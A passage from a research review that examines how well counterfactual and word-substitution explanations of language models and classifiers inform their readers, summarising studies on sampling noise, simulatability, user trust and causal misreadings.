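They also compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 showed more change than sampling noise could explain, including two in which the edit was a gender swap. Compared with paraphrasing, 12 of those 14 had no significant effect by any measure. The two tests use different statistics, and the one against paraphrases is more demanding, so their results are not exactly comparable. Still, someone who had controlled only for sampling noise would have reported many effects that rewording might explain.

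### Searching until something flips

The calculations so far assume that someone chose one edit in advance. A program that tries many edits and displays the one that worked is much more likely to find a flip. For example, if each harmless edit has a 14% chance of flipping the answer and a program tries ten independent edits, the chance that none of them flips it is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. The program will therefore find at least one flip about 78% of the time, even though none of its edits should affect the answer.

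The figure would probably be lower in practice, because some prompts flip more easily than others. Faghih and colleagues use the same formula, 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ, for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, but they calculate it for each question separately and then average the results. In the extreme case, 14% of prompts would flip after every edit and the rest would never flip. Ten edits would then produce a flip for only 14% of prompts, the same share as one edit.

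CELL searches in this way, so readers of its explanations would need to know how many edits failed before the one shown. Rerunning the chosen pair would reveal a flip caused by chance in sampling, but not a stable reaction to an irrelevant feature of the wording, which a search is also good at finding. A fair control would be an equally long search among edits that keep the meaning, with a count of how often it also finds a flip.

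### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the word is irrelevant. Suppose editing the word lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. "Yes" is still the most probable answer, and if someone runs each prompt once, both answers will be "yes" about 81% of the time. Yet the edit has tripled the share of people who are told "no", from 5% to 15%.

Yang and colleagues found a real effect of this kind when they gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer for about 31 more biographies than paraphrasing did, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about half a unit, which cuts the odds by nearly 40%. A 50% probability of "professor"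 would fall to about 38%. The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size didn't change its answer. Almost any single pair would therefore have suggested that gender made no difference, although the bias was clear across the whole set.

Researchers who count only flips can make the same mistake. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models mention an edit that affected them. The test records a failure only when the answer flips, so a model can score well just because its answers rarely flip. The study therefore also measures how far the model's probabilities moved. Ordinary chatbot users cannot do this because they see only the answer, not the probabilities behind it. The closest substitute is to run the prompts many times.

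Flip rates also ignore direction. Suppose every flip caused by swapping the gender went from "professor" to "nurse", while flips caused by paraphrasing went equally often in both directions. The two flip rates could be the same, even though only the gender swap would show a bias. This limits another result from Yang and colleagues, who tested two Llama models on 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, taken from a discrimination benchmark. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by one unit on average, twice the shift in the occupation test. Yet none of 14 changes in race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. Those tests compared the size of the changes but not their direction, so they could have missed a moderate but consistent preference.

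### Sensitivity and wrongful reliance

Even a well-established effect of gender does not show that the model did something wrong. Yang and colleagues say their method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be. A doctor considering ovarian cancer has to take the patient's sex into account. Gourabathina and colleagues removed such cases so that the remaining decisions should not depend on gender. A reader who sees a single pair has to judge without help whether the attribute should matter. In the Llama 2 pair about rich people, the model may be stereotyping the two groups or giving each suitable advice.

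A high paraphrase baseline is itself a problem. If a model changes about one diagnosis in seven when someone rewords a sentence, it is unreliable for men and women alike. A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whether phrasing or prejudice caused it. A reader may therefore correctly conclude from a gender pair that something is wrong with the model, but misidentify the problem.

### How much evidence each conclusion needs

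One run of each prompt does not even establish that the word "rich" mattered in the Llama 2 pair, because the model might have given either answer to either prompt. The table shows what a reader can conclude as the evidence improves.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each prompt | The model gave these two answers on this occasion | Whether the edit had any effect |
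| Many runs of each prompt | The edit changed how often the model gives certain answers | Whether the attribute or the wording was responsible |
| Many runs, with matched paraphrases | The edit had more effect than harmless rewording of the same size | Whether other ways of expressing the attribute would do the same, and whether the model ought to respond to it |

The baseline in Yang and colleagues' study is an average over many cases, with one paraphrase for each edit. Judging a single chatbot answer by the same standard would take several paraphrases of that one prompt and several runs of each. A word-substitution explanation normally shows two answers, while five paraphrases and ten runs per prompt would produce 70, including the answers to the original and edited prompts.

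## Experiments on predicting what the model will do

A counterfactual can be well supported without teaching its reader anything. Experimenters usually test whether an explanation helps by asking people to predict the model's output, first without the explanation and then with it. The difference between the two accuracies is called the gain in simulatability. If people correctly predict 60% of a model's yes-or-no answers unaided and 70% after reading its explanations, the gain is ten percentage points. The 70% is hard to interpret without the unaided score, because people often guess correctly from general knowledge, and random guessing would get about half the answers right.

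*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), following a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, distinguishes forward from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input, sometimes while seeing the explanation of that output. The explanation can reveal the answer. For example, anyone who reads "penguins cannot fly" knows what the model answered about penguins. Some experimenters therefore show explanations during practice and remove them for the test. Counterfactual simulation is the test with edited prompts described earlier.

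None of the experiments below had lay people read a word-substitution explanation of a chatbot's answer and then predict another answer. The only experiment with an explicitly contrastive explanation tested specialists. Those with less specialized participants used other kinds of explanation, or none.

### Highlights that contrast two words

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses saliency, which highlights the influential words in a prompt instead of replacing them. GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary saliency usually marks "from" as the most influential word, because it comes just before the prediction and calls for a verb ending in "-ing". This doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", since both end in "-ing".

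Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between two scores. Write *q*(*t* | *x*) for the score that the model gives the word it chose, the target, after the prompt *x*, and *q*(*f* | *x*) for the score of the foil. For each prompt word *x*ᵢ, which the model represents as a list of numbers, the program calculates:

*g*(*x*ᵢ) = ∂[*q*(*t* | *x*) − *q*(*f* | *x*)] / ∂*x*ᵢ

This gradient measures how much the target's lead over the foil would change if the numbers for that word changed slightly. The program multiplies the gradient by those numbers, which gives a positive score to words that favor the target and a negative score to words that favor the foil. Evidence that supports both equally cancels out, so "from" loses most of its importance. The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking". Another version, contrastive erasure, blanks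 out each word in turn and measures how much the target's lead shrinks. This is more like word substitution than the gradient method is, although it leaves the gap empty.

Before involving readers, Yin and Neubig checked the highlights against grammar. They used minimal pairs such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", where "teenagers" determines which ending is correct. Contrastive highlights picked out the deciding word more reliably than ordinary saliency overall. They did worse in some cases where that word came directly before the prediction, a position that ordinary saliency tends to highlight.

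In the prediction test, participants saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and chose the one that GPT-2 had favored. They also said whether the explanation had been useful. Each participant worked through ten word pairs with 40 sentences per pair. All 40 sentences for a pair came with the same type of explanation, or with none. Yin and Neubig arranged the sentences so that GPT-2 was right exactly half the time, so someone who always chose the correct English word would have scored 50%.

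The 4,000 judgments split evenly into 800 per condition:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Ordinary gradient | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

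Participants made slightly more correct predictions with contrastive highlights than with ordinary ones, 13 more out of 800 for the gradient method and 12 more for erasure. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and word pairs, the advantage was 1.5 percentage points, at the usual threshold of significance (*p* = 0.050). Contrastive highlights improved accuracy by about three to four points over no explanation.

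When GPT-2 chose the wrong word, participants' predictions were close to chance in every condition. They did much better when it was right, probably because they also thought that word fit the sentence. This is discouraging if such explanations are meant to help people anticipate a model's mistakes.

Participants also called contrastive erasure useful 18 percentage points more often than ordinary erasure, but their predictions were only 1.5 points more accurate with it. Their ratings were still related to accuracy, since they were right 70.5% of the time when they found contrastive erasure useful and 53.7% when they did not. However, they may have been more likely to call an explanation useful when the sentence was easy.

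All ten participants were graduate students in machine learning. They presumably knew what a highlighted word does and doesn't imply about a model, yet they gained only a few points. Lay readers might gain less, or they might gain more from a plainer format, but the experiment can't show which. It is evidence that choosing a foil makes saliency a little more informative for specialists looking at a model from 2019.

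### Predicting the answers to other questions

Chatbots can also explain their answers in sentences, and these explanations often imply how they would answer other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers match what their explanations imply. In one example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to agree that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

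Chen and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted those who answered at least 9 of 11 qualifying questions correctly. The workers read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then decided whether these implied an answer to a new question. They decided that nothing followed for roughly four in ten of the new questions. When they did infer an answer, it matched the model's actual answer 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4.

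The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations improved accuracy, because nobody made predictions without one. Chen and colleagues showed that the content of the explanations mattered. When they forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, the share of predictions that matched the model's answers fell from 83% to 38%, because people relied on the false explanations.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. These ratings barely correlated with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers (about 0.02, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect). Disagreement among the raters was too small to account for this, since their ratings correlated with one another at 0.38. Readers therefore can't tell from the quality of an explanation's reasoning whether the model's other answers will be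 consistent with it.

The workers were probably closer to lay readers than machine-learning students are, but the rules kept them from reading as lay people normally would. Chen and colleagues told them to treat the task as one of logical implication, because free guesses varied too much. For instance, after reading an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, people disagreed about whether they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Without such rules, readers of a word-substitution explanation will also disagree about which other inputs it applies to.

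### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), and an edited version of the question. This counterfactual served as a test rather than an explanation: participants predicted the robot's answer to it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a later phase, they did the same with GPT-4's self-explanation in view.

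Some edits replaced the key term with a synonym or a broader term, which is the closest any of these prediction tests came to word substitution. Others changed a quantity word ("all birds" to "some birds"), added background facts, or introduced a condition contrary to fact. The remaining questions were follow-ups that the researchers had asked language models to write. There were 100 test questions of each kind.

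| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Word of quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Contrary condition introduced | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

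Overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. For word substitution, the gain was four predictions out of 100. Even if nobody switched from a right prediction to a wrong one, chance alone would produce four switches in the same direction about one time in eight.

Participants did well on word substitution before they read any explanation. Their written comments suggest this was because many assumed the robot would give the same answer when an edited question looked much like the original. That rule is sensible, but it fails when an edit flips the answer, and those are the edits a word-substitution explanation would show.

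The contrary conditions had the opposite effect. Participants' accuracy was 36%, so they would have done better by reversing every guess. They probably expected the new condition to reverse the robot's answer more often than it did, and the instructions had mentioned "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical pattern. The self-explanations were little help because they often did not address the condition that had changed. In one item, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because their shape and weight are different and the game would damage them. The edited question supposed that the Oscars had been modified to match the specifications of bowling pins. This removes the objection about shape and weight but not the one about damage, so a reader could defend either prediction.

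Confidence, meanwhile, rose from 3.21 to 4.38, which on the study's scale is from slightly above "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident". The two changes are in different units, but a person who has gained two points of accuracy has little reason to feel so much surer. One participant reasoned that because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer and could draw people away from a correct first guess.

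The explanations may not account for all of the increase in confidence. Every participant did the task first without explanations and then with them, on the same items, and no group repeated it without explanations. Some of the increase could come from practice or from thinking about each question twice. So could some of the small gain in accuracy, which further weakens the evidence that the explanations helped. The averages also don't show whether confidence grew as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, so they can't establish how badly readers were misled.

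The 28 participants were bachelor's, master's and doctoral students who volunteered, and most had an interest in AI research. Eighteen used language models frequently, and only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. They represent lay readers better than Yin and Neubig's ten specialists do, but they were still young, educated and knew chatbots well. Less experienced readers might rely on a fluent explanation even more, though that is a guess.

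### People who make the edits themselves

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States make many edits to hotel reviews, rather than read about one, and see how classifiers that labelled the reviews as genuine or fake responded. People recognize fake reviews only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for the classifiers, so participants could not predict the output just by judging the review themselves.

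Each participant first guessed the classifier's label. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier would change its label, while the screen showed its current label and confidence after each edit. They had to preserve the guest's experience, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff. A test review followed every two practice reviews. Some groups of participants saw explanations with the practice reviews, but no group saw them with the test reviews. Over 90 minutes, the average participant saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

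None of the explanations improved people's guesses. For a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model that predates today's chatbots, participants who saw no explanations guessed 57.1% of labels correctly. Those who saw highlights from two popular methods did about the same, scoring 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. These figures combine practice and test reviews, so they may understate what people had learned by the end of the session.

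Some participants did learn to manipulate the classifier. Arora and colleagues trained a much simpler program to imitate BERT and listed the 20 words it associated most strongly with each label. Participants who saw these 40 words during practice, along with highlights based on the same program, flipped 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for those without explanations. They guessed the classifier's label for unedited reviews correctly 55.7% of the time, which was no better than the other participants.

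Flipping a label is easier in one respect than predicting it. A person needs to know only that a certain word pushes the label towards "genuine", and can test this by trying the word. To predict the label of a new review, they have to weigh all its words against one another. Similarly, someone who reads a word-substitution explanation may learn which word changes the output without learning what the model will do with the next prompt.

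The results also suggest that general information helps more than explanations of single cases. The list of 40 words, which described the classifier's behavior across thousands of reviews, helped people predict its output, while LIME and integrated gradients, which marked the words that mattered in one review, did not help with later reviews. If the same holds for chatbots, a short list of words that regularly change the answers would help a reader more than one striking pair of examples.

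Every group had the live editor, including the one without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much people learned from editing alone. But after a long session of making edits and seeing their effects, people were only slightly better than chance at predicting this classifier. Reading one edit chosen by a program gives a person much less information, although a chatbot's answers may be easier to predict than a fake-review detector's.

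### What people infer from one answer to the next

People form expectations about a model even without an explanation. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how seeing one answer changes these expectations. Respondents on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online surveys, estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to moral philosophy.

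For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate for one question after seeing the model's answer to the other. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not affect their estimates for arithmetic. This somewhat eases the worry that readers will generalize wildly from a single exchange. But people do generalize between questions that seem related to them, and the model's performance on those questions may not be related. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics problem raised their estimate for a basic arithmetic problem, which Llama 2 then got wrong. Llama 2 also correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another that was worded almost identically.

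A model's mistakes seem to affect people's opinions of it more than its successes do. Vafa and colleagues trained a BERT model on the survey responses and used it to estimate that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. An explanation that shows a bad answer next to a good one might therefore change a reader's opinion of a chatbot more than either answer would on its own, but the survey did not present answers in pairs.

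Vafa and colleagues used the same BERT model to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight language models. The fit was best for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, when users rely on a model if they think it is more likely right than wrong, but worst for GPT-4 when users want to be 99% sure. This suggests that people expect too much of a capable model after seeing it succeed. The differences at the 99% threshold were small (scores from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1), and they depend on simulated beliefs about 500 sampled pairs of questions.

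The survey measured whether people expected an answer to be correct, which they can do without any idea of what the answer would be. Its respondents are still the closest to the general public in any of these studies. The near-identical football puzzles are a reason for caution about explanations that substitute words, because people assume a small edit makes a small difference, but the model's output may change a lot.

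### Language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so several studies from 2026 give the prediction test to another language model. The simplest method is to prompt a model to answer as the reader would. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains two copies of a substitute model to imitate the target model, one with explanations and one without. An explanation method's score is the difference in accuracy between the two copies.

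Results look better when other models stand in for people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), whose authors include Mayne, a model's self-explanations improved other models' predictions of its behavior by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the models that explained themselves best, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A model's explanation can evidently carry some information about its behavior even if its self-generated counterfactuals are unreliable.

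Substitutes also make it practical to compare many formats. For *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three small models would answer a question about a passage, given their answer to another question about the same passage. They measured the gain in exactly matching answers:

| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
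|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Naming a single word was practically useless for predicting what the model would do. This result does not transfer directly to word-substitution explanations, which also show the replacement word and the new answer, but it suggests that most of their information is not in the identity of the important word.

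Most of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning remained when Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning of one model and asked it to predict a different one. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the task was to predict Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was to predict the other two models. Much of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, for instance that it did not contain the answer, rather than about how a particular model behaves. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* names a related problem, that simulators can bypass explanations. A capable model may predict correctly by working out the answer itself, in which case a high score does not show that the explanation helped.

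A test in *Would this change your answer?* comes closest to word substitution. A predictor model reads a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimates whether the edit would change a certain behavior. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in one of 30. They also gave the predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. Explanations that models learned to write in the study helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

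If the same explanation helps one reader and harms another, a study's result depends on which substitute it uses for human readers. Hong and Roth's January study allows a direct comparison because it tested two models as well as people. Self-explanations raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points on average, compared with about 15 for the stronger model, GPT-4.1, and two for people.

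Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a model's refusal to guess as an error, while people had to choose yes or no. On follow-up questions written by GPT-4, step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised GPT-4.1's score from 66% to 81%, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed on 92% of questions instead of 77%. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 86% to 88%. This pattern resembles what happened to the human participants' confidence.

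The models' individual predictions often differed from people's, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human participants on about 60% of questions and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. On questions with a replaced key term, agreement between GPT-4.1 and the participants fell from 60% without explanations to 48% with them, apparently because the same explanations shifted their predictions in different directions.

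More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another. But those workers had passed an exam and were following rules about logical implication. A language model can apply such rules too, so it may replace a trained annotator without resembling an untrained reader. The survey by Vafa and colleagues also suggests this. They gave GPT-4 ten examples and asked it to predict when an answer would change someone's expectations. It did worse than a simple formula that used only whether the answer was correct and whether both questions came from the same task. BERT, a far smaller model trained on more than 18,000 human responses, did best.

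A substitute can show whether an explanation contains information that some reader could use, and can cheaply eliminate formats that seem to contain none. It can't show what a lay person will notice, misread or feel sure about unless researchers have first compared it with lay people on the same task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* justifies its substitutes by citing a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgments of how useful explanations are. Even where that correlation holds, it concerns opinions about explanations, and in Yin and Neubig's experiment such opinions changed far more than participants' predictions did.

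## Experiments on what lay readers infer beyond the explanation

An explanation may lead people to form beliefs about a model, or about the world, even if they cannot predict the model's next answer. Several experiments measured those beliefs, along with people's satisfaction and trust. Most used classifiers on tabular data. The input was a short row of facts about a person, such as weight or income, and the output was usually one of two labels. The explanation was a complete sentence, for example that Sarah would have been under the legal driving limit if she had drunk three units of alcohol instead of four.

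A word-substitution explanation helps its reader less, because the reader has to put the difference between two answers into words. A chatbot's answers also vary between runs, whereas these classifiers always gave the same label to the same row. Results from classifiers of tabular data therefore apply to chatbots only under certain conditions, which differ by finding.

### Better liked than causal explanations, but not clearly more useful

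In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether sentences like the one about Sarah help people more than ordinary causal explanations. They invented an app called SafeLimit, which used a standard blood alcohol formula to judge whether someone was over the limit from five facts: units drunk, weight, minutes spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. The 127 participants, recruited through Prolific, were native English speakers aged 18 to 74. They were not asked about their knowledge of AI, so most were probably lay readers.

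In the first part, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation of the decision. A second group read a causal explanation, such as "Sarah is over the limit because she drank 4 units", and a control group read only the decision, such as "Sarah is over the limit". In the second part, everyone judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

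| Group | Participants | Correct judgments | Satisfaction (8–40) | Trust (8–40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The counterfactual group was more accurate than the control group by 4.6 percentage points, or fewer than four cases out of 80. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003) but small, given that the group had read 40 explanations of the same formula. The causal group's accuracy fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

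The two kinds of explanation differed more in participants' ratings. The counterfactual group reported higher satisfaction (*d* = 0.76) and trust (*d* = 0.88) than the causal group. Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation between objective and subjective measures, because people preferred the counterfactual explanations but did not learn significantly more from them. However, the counterfactual group was not significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group, which received no explanation. The difference may therefore have more to do with the causal explanations, which only repeated a value from the table, than with the counterfactual ones.

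Understanding and satisfaction also diverged in other experiments, though not always in the same direction. Warren and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues of a simulated app for people with diabetes. Participants who read contrastive rules reported understanding the app better than those who read no explanation, but they predicted its output no better and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites the opposite result from Wang and Yin, whose counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions but did not reliably increase their confidence.

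Counterfactuals can also change people's decisions. *Imaginative Thought* describes experiments in which people chose one of two programs and an AI system recommended the other. When the system added that earlier outcomes would have been worse with the program they had chosen, between a third and nearly half of participants switched. A causal explanation, that earlier outcomes were good because of the recommended program, did not seem to have this effect. Those who switched may not have understood how the system arrived at its recommendation.

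Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features, which take one of a few values, with continuous features, which lie on a scale. Between the first and second parts, participants got better at judging cases about gender or a full stomach, but not cases about weight, drinking time or the number of units. They improved whichever explanation they had read, probably because of practice. The researchers suggest that the number of possible values matters. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60.

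A word in a prompt fits neither type neatly. Swapping "he" for "she" resembles changing a two-valued feature, and readers might learn its effect from a few examples. Replacing "way" with "price" is different because thousands of other words could have gone in the same place. The gain in accuracy would carry over to chatbots only if their answers depended in a regular way on a few visible features of the prompt. Readers would probably also need to see dozens of explanations instead of one.

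Another weakness of the accuracy scores is that participants had to judge whether each person was over the limit, rather than predict the app's decision. The app followed an accepted formula, so it matched the real world more closely than most AI systems do. Anyone who learned about the app therefore also learned about alcohol, and people who already knew about alcohol could answer without thinking about the app.

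### Mistaking facts about the model for facts about the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested what people conclude when the factors a model uses to predict an outcome may not cause it. Participants imagined that their friend Tom had asked for advice on getting a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a person's salary. Others, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse apartment, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as an office plant, seem unrelated to it.

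In the first experiment, Tešić and Hahn divided 93 people from Prolific into three groups. The control group read nothing about AI. The prediction group read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The counterfactuals were explicitly about the system's prediction, not about what Tom would earn.

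Participants then answered questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether they would expect employees with that factor to have higher salaries, which depends only on correlation. Another was whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to try to raise his salary, which makes sense only if the factor causes higher pay.

The explanation group gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (*p* < 0.001 for both comparisons), but its expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from the prediction group's (*p* = 0.36). The counterfactuals made people more willing to advise Tom to act without clearly changing how well they thought the factors predicted salary. They did not strengthen recommendations about getting an advanced degree or choosing between the private and public sectors, which people already made without any explanation.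 The overall effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people.

The set-up may have encouraged the mistake. Participants read that they had found the system while looking for ways to help Tom, so they could reasonably take its output as advice. The system was also fictional, and every explanation presented its factor as favourable. But people do consult chatbots for advice, and these participants were close to the lay readers in question, rating their familiarity with AI at an average of 2.8 out of 7 in the first experiment and 2.9 in the second.

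Whether it is a mistake to draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model depends on what the person wants to change. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, an applicant has good reason to care about the model's decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that even this applicant makes assumptions, for instance that the explanation will still hold if some of her other circumstances change while she follows it. With a complex model, that assumption may be false. Tom is in a worse position, because his employer does not use the system's prediction to set his salary.

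Chatbot users would make the same mistake if they saw a model raise its estimate of Tom's pay when the prompt mentioned an office plant, and took the change as information about salaries. A pair of answers lacks the reminder Tešić and Hahn's participants had, that this is what "the AI system would have predicted", so chatbot users may make the mistake more easily. They could similarly read a model's simulated choices as traits of real groups of people.

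The mistake is harder to spot with a chatbot than with the salary system. A chatbot is trained on text in which people discuss causes, so its claim that a degree raises salaries may be true. A reader could therefore reach a correct belief from a pair that provides no evidence for it.

### Correcting the mistake with a note

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment also tested a correction. About half of the participants in each condition read an "Important note", shown on its own page and again before the questions. The explanation group's version said that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it. It also said that the explanations described correlations the system had found, not actual causes.

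The note lowered the explanation group's recommendations (*p* = 0.01) to a level not significantly different from that of people who had read only the prediction, so it roughly cancelled what the counterfactuals had added. The recommendations were still higher than those of the control groups, which had read nothing about an AI system. In this experiment, unlike the first, the prediction alone had made people more willing to recommend the factors, and the note did not significantly reduce that effect.

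The conditions favoured the warning, because participants saw it just before they answered and it described the exact mistake the questions measured. The experiment did not test whether they would remember the warning a week later or apply it to a different system.

For a chatbot, the note would have to warn that neither answer in a pair is necessarily true. Tešić and Hahn's result supports such a note only if readers connect the warning with the conclusion they are about to draw. The questions in the salary experiment made that connection easy, but chatbot users can draw many different conclusions.

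### What high ratings measure

Researchers who have people evaluate counterfactuals often ask only for ratings. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) had 206 people from Prolific rate 30 scenarios on eight scales, and kept the answers of 196. They based the scenarios on the output of counterfactual algorithms for commonly used datasets, including ones about income and diabetes. They altered some so that the set ranged from sensible advice to impossible changes, such as a different age.

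Understandability received the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 6. Respondents rated the statement "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well", and the researchers had deliberately made every explanation easy to read. Satisfaction averaged only 3.0, with individual scenarios ranging from 1.4 to 5.2. None of the eight scales had a right answer. Respondents did not have to predict what the model would do in another case or choose which conclusions the explanation supported, so someone who misread every scenario could still have given high ratings.

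A high trust rating can result from a misreading. The trust scale used the statement "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". If the desired outcome is a higher income and the explanation describes a program that predicts income, people who agree with the statement may be making the mistake that Tešić and Hahn measured.

Low ratings can be misleading too. Domnich and colleagues created examples of poor fairness by using explanations that recommended changes to features such as gender or age. Respondents have good reason to give such recommendations low ratings. But an explanation that shows a decision depended on gender may be the most important one for a reader to see, because that dependence may be a sign of discrimination. A developer who selected explanations by their ratings could hide evidence of the problem.

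Ratings on every pair of scales except complexity and fairness were also significantly correlated, which suggests that people judged each scenario as a whole. Someone who liked the advice may also have rated it as more consistent and complete.

Domnich and colleagues then trained language models to predict whether an explanation's average rating would be low, medium or high. The best models were right 85% of the time, or 81% for scenarios not seen in training. A developer could use such a model as a cheap substitute for a panel of raters, but would learn only which explanations people are likely to approve of. The researchers warn that developers might optimize explanations for high predicted ratings from the model instead of relevance to people.

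Asking people which explanation they prefer has a similar problem, because their answers don't show whether they understand the model. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual closest to the original case only 63.81% of the time. This is a warning for methods such as CELL, which search for the smallest edit. But a larger follow-up study, with 41 participants, used realistic scenarios in which people needed credit. People in that position may sensibly prefer changes they could make, so their choices show what they would rather do.

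Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, collected ratings of edited text, which is closer to what a chatbot user would read. In their method, iFlip, a language model rewrites a text and a classifier checks whether the text's label has changed. If it hasn't, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, up to a fixed number of attempts.

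Three people who were proficient in English rated edits of ten news articles, which the classifier sorted into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They rated edits from iFlip and two earlier methods on a scale from 1 to 6:

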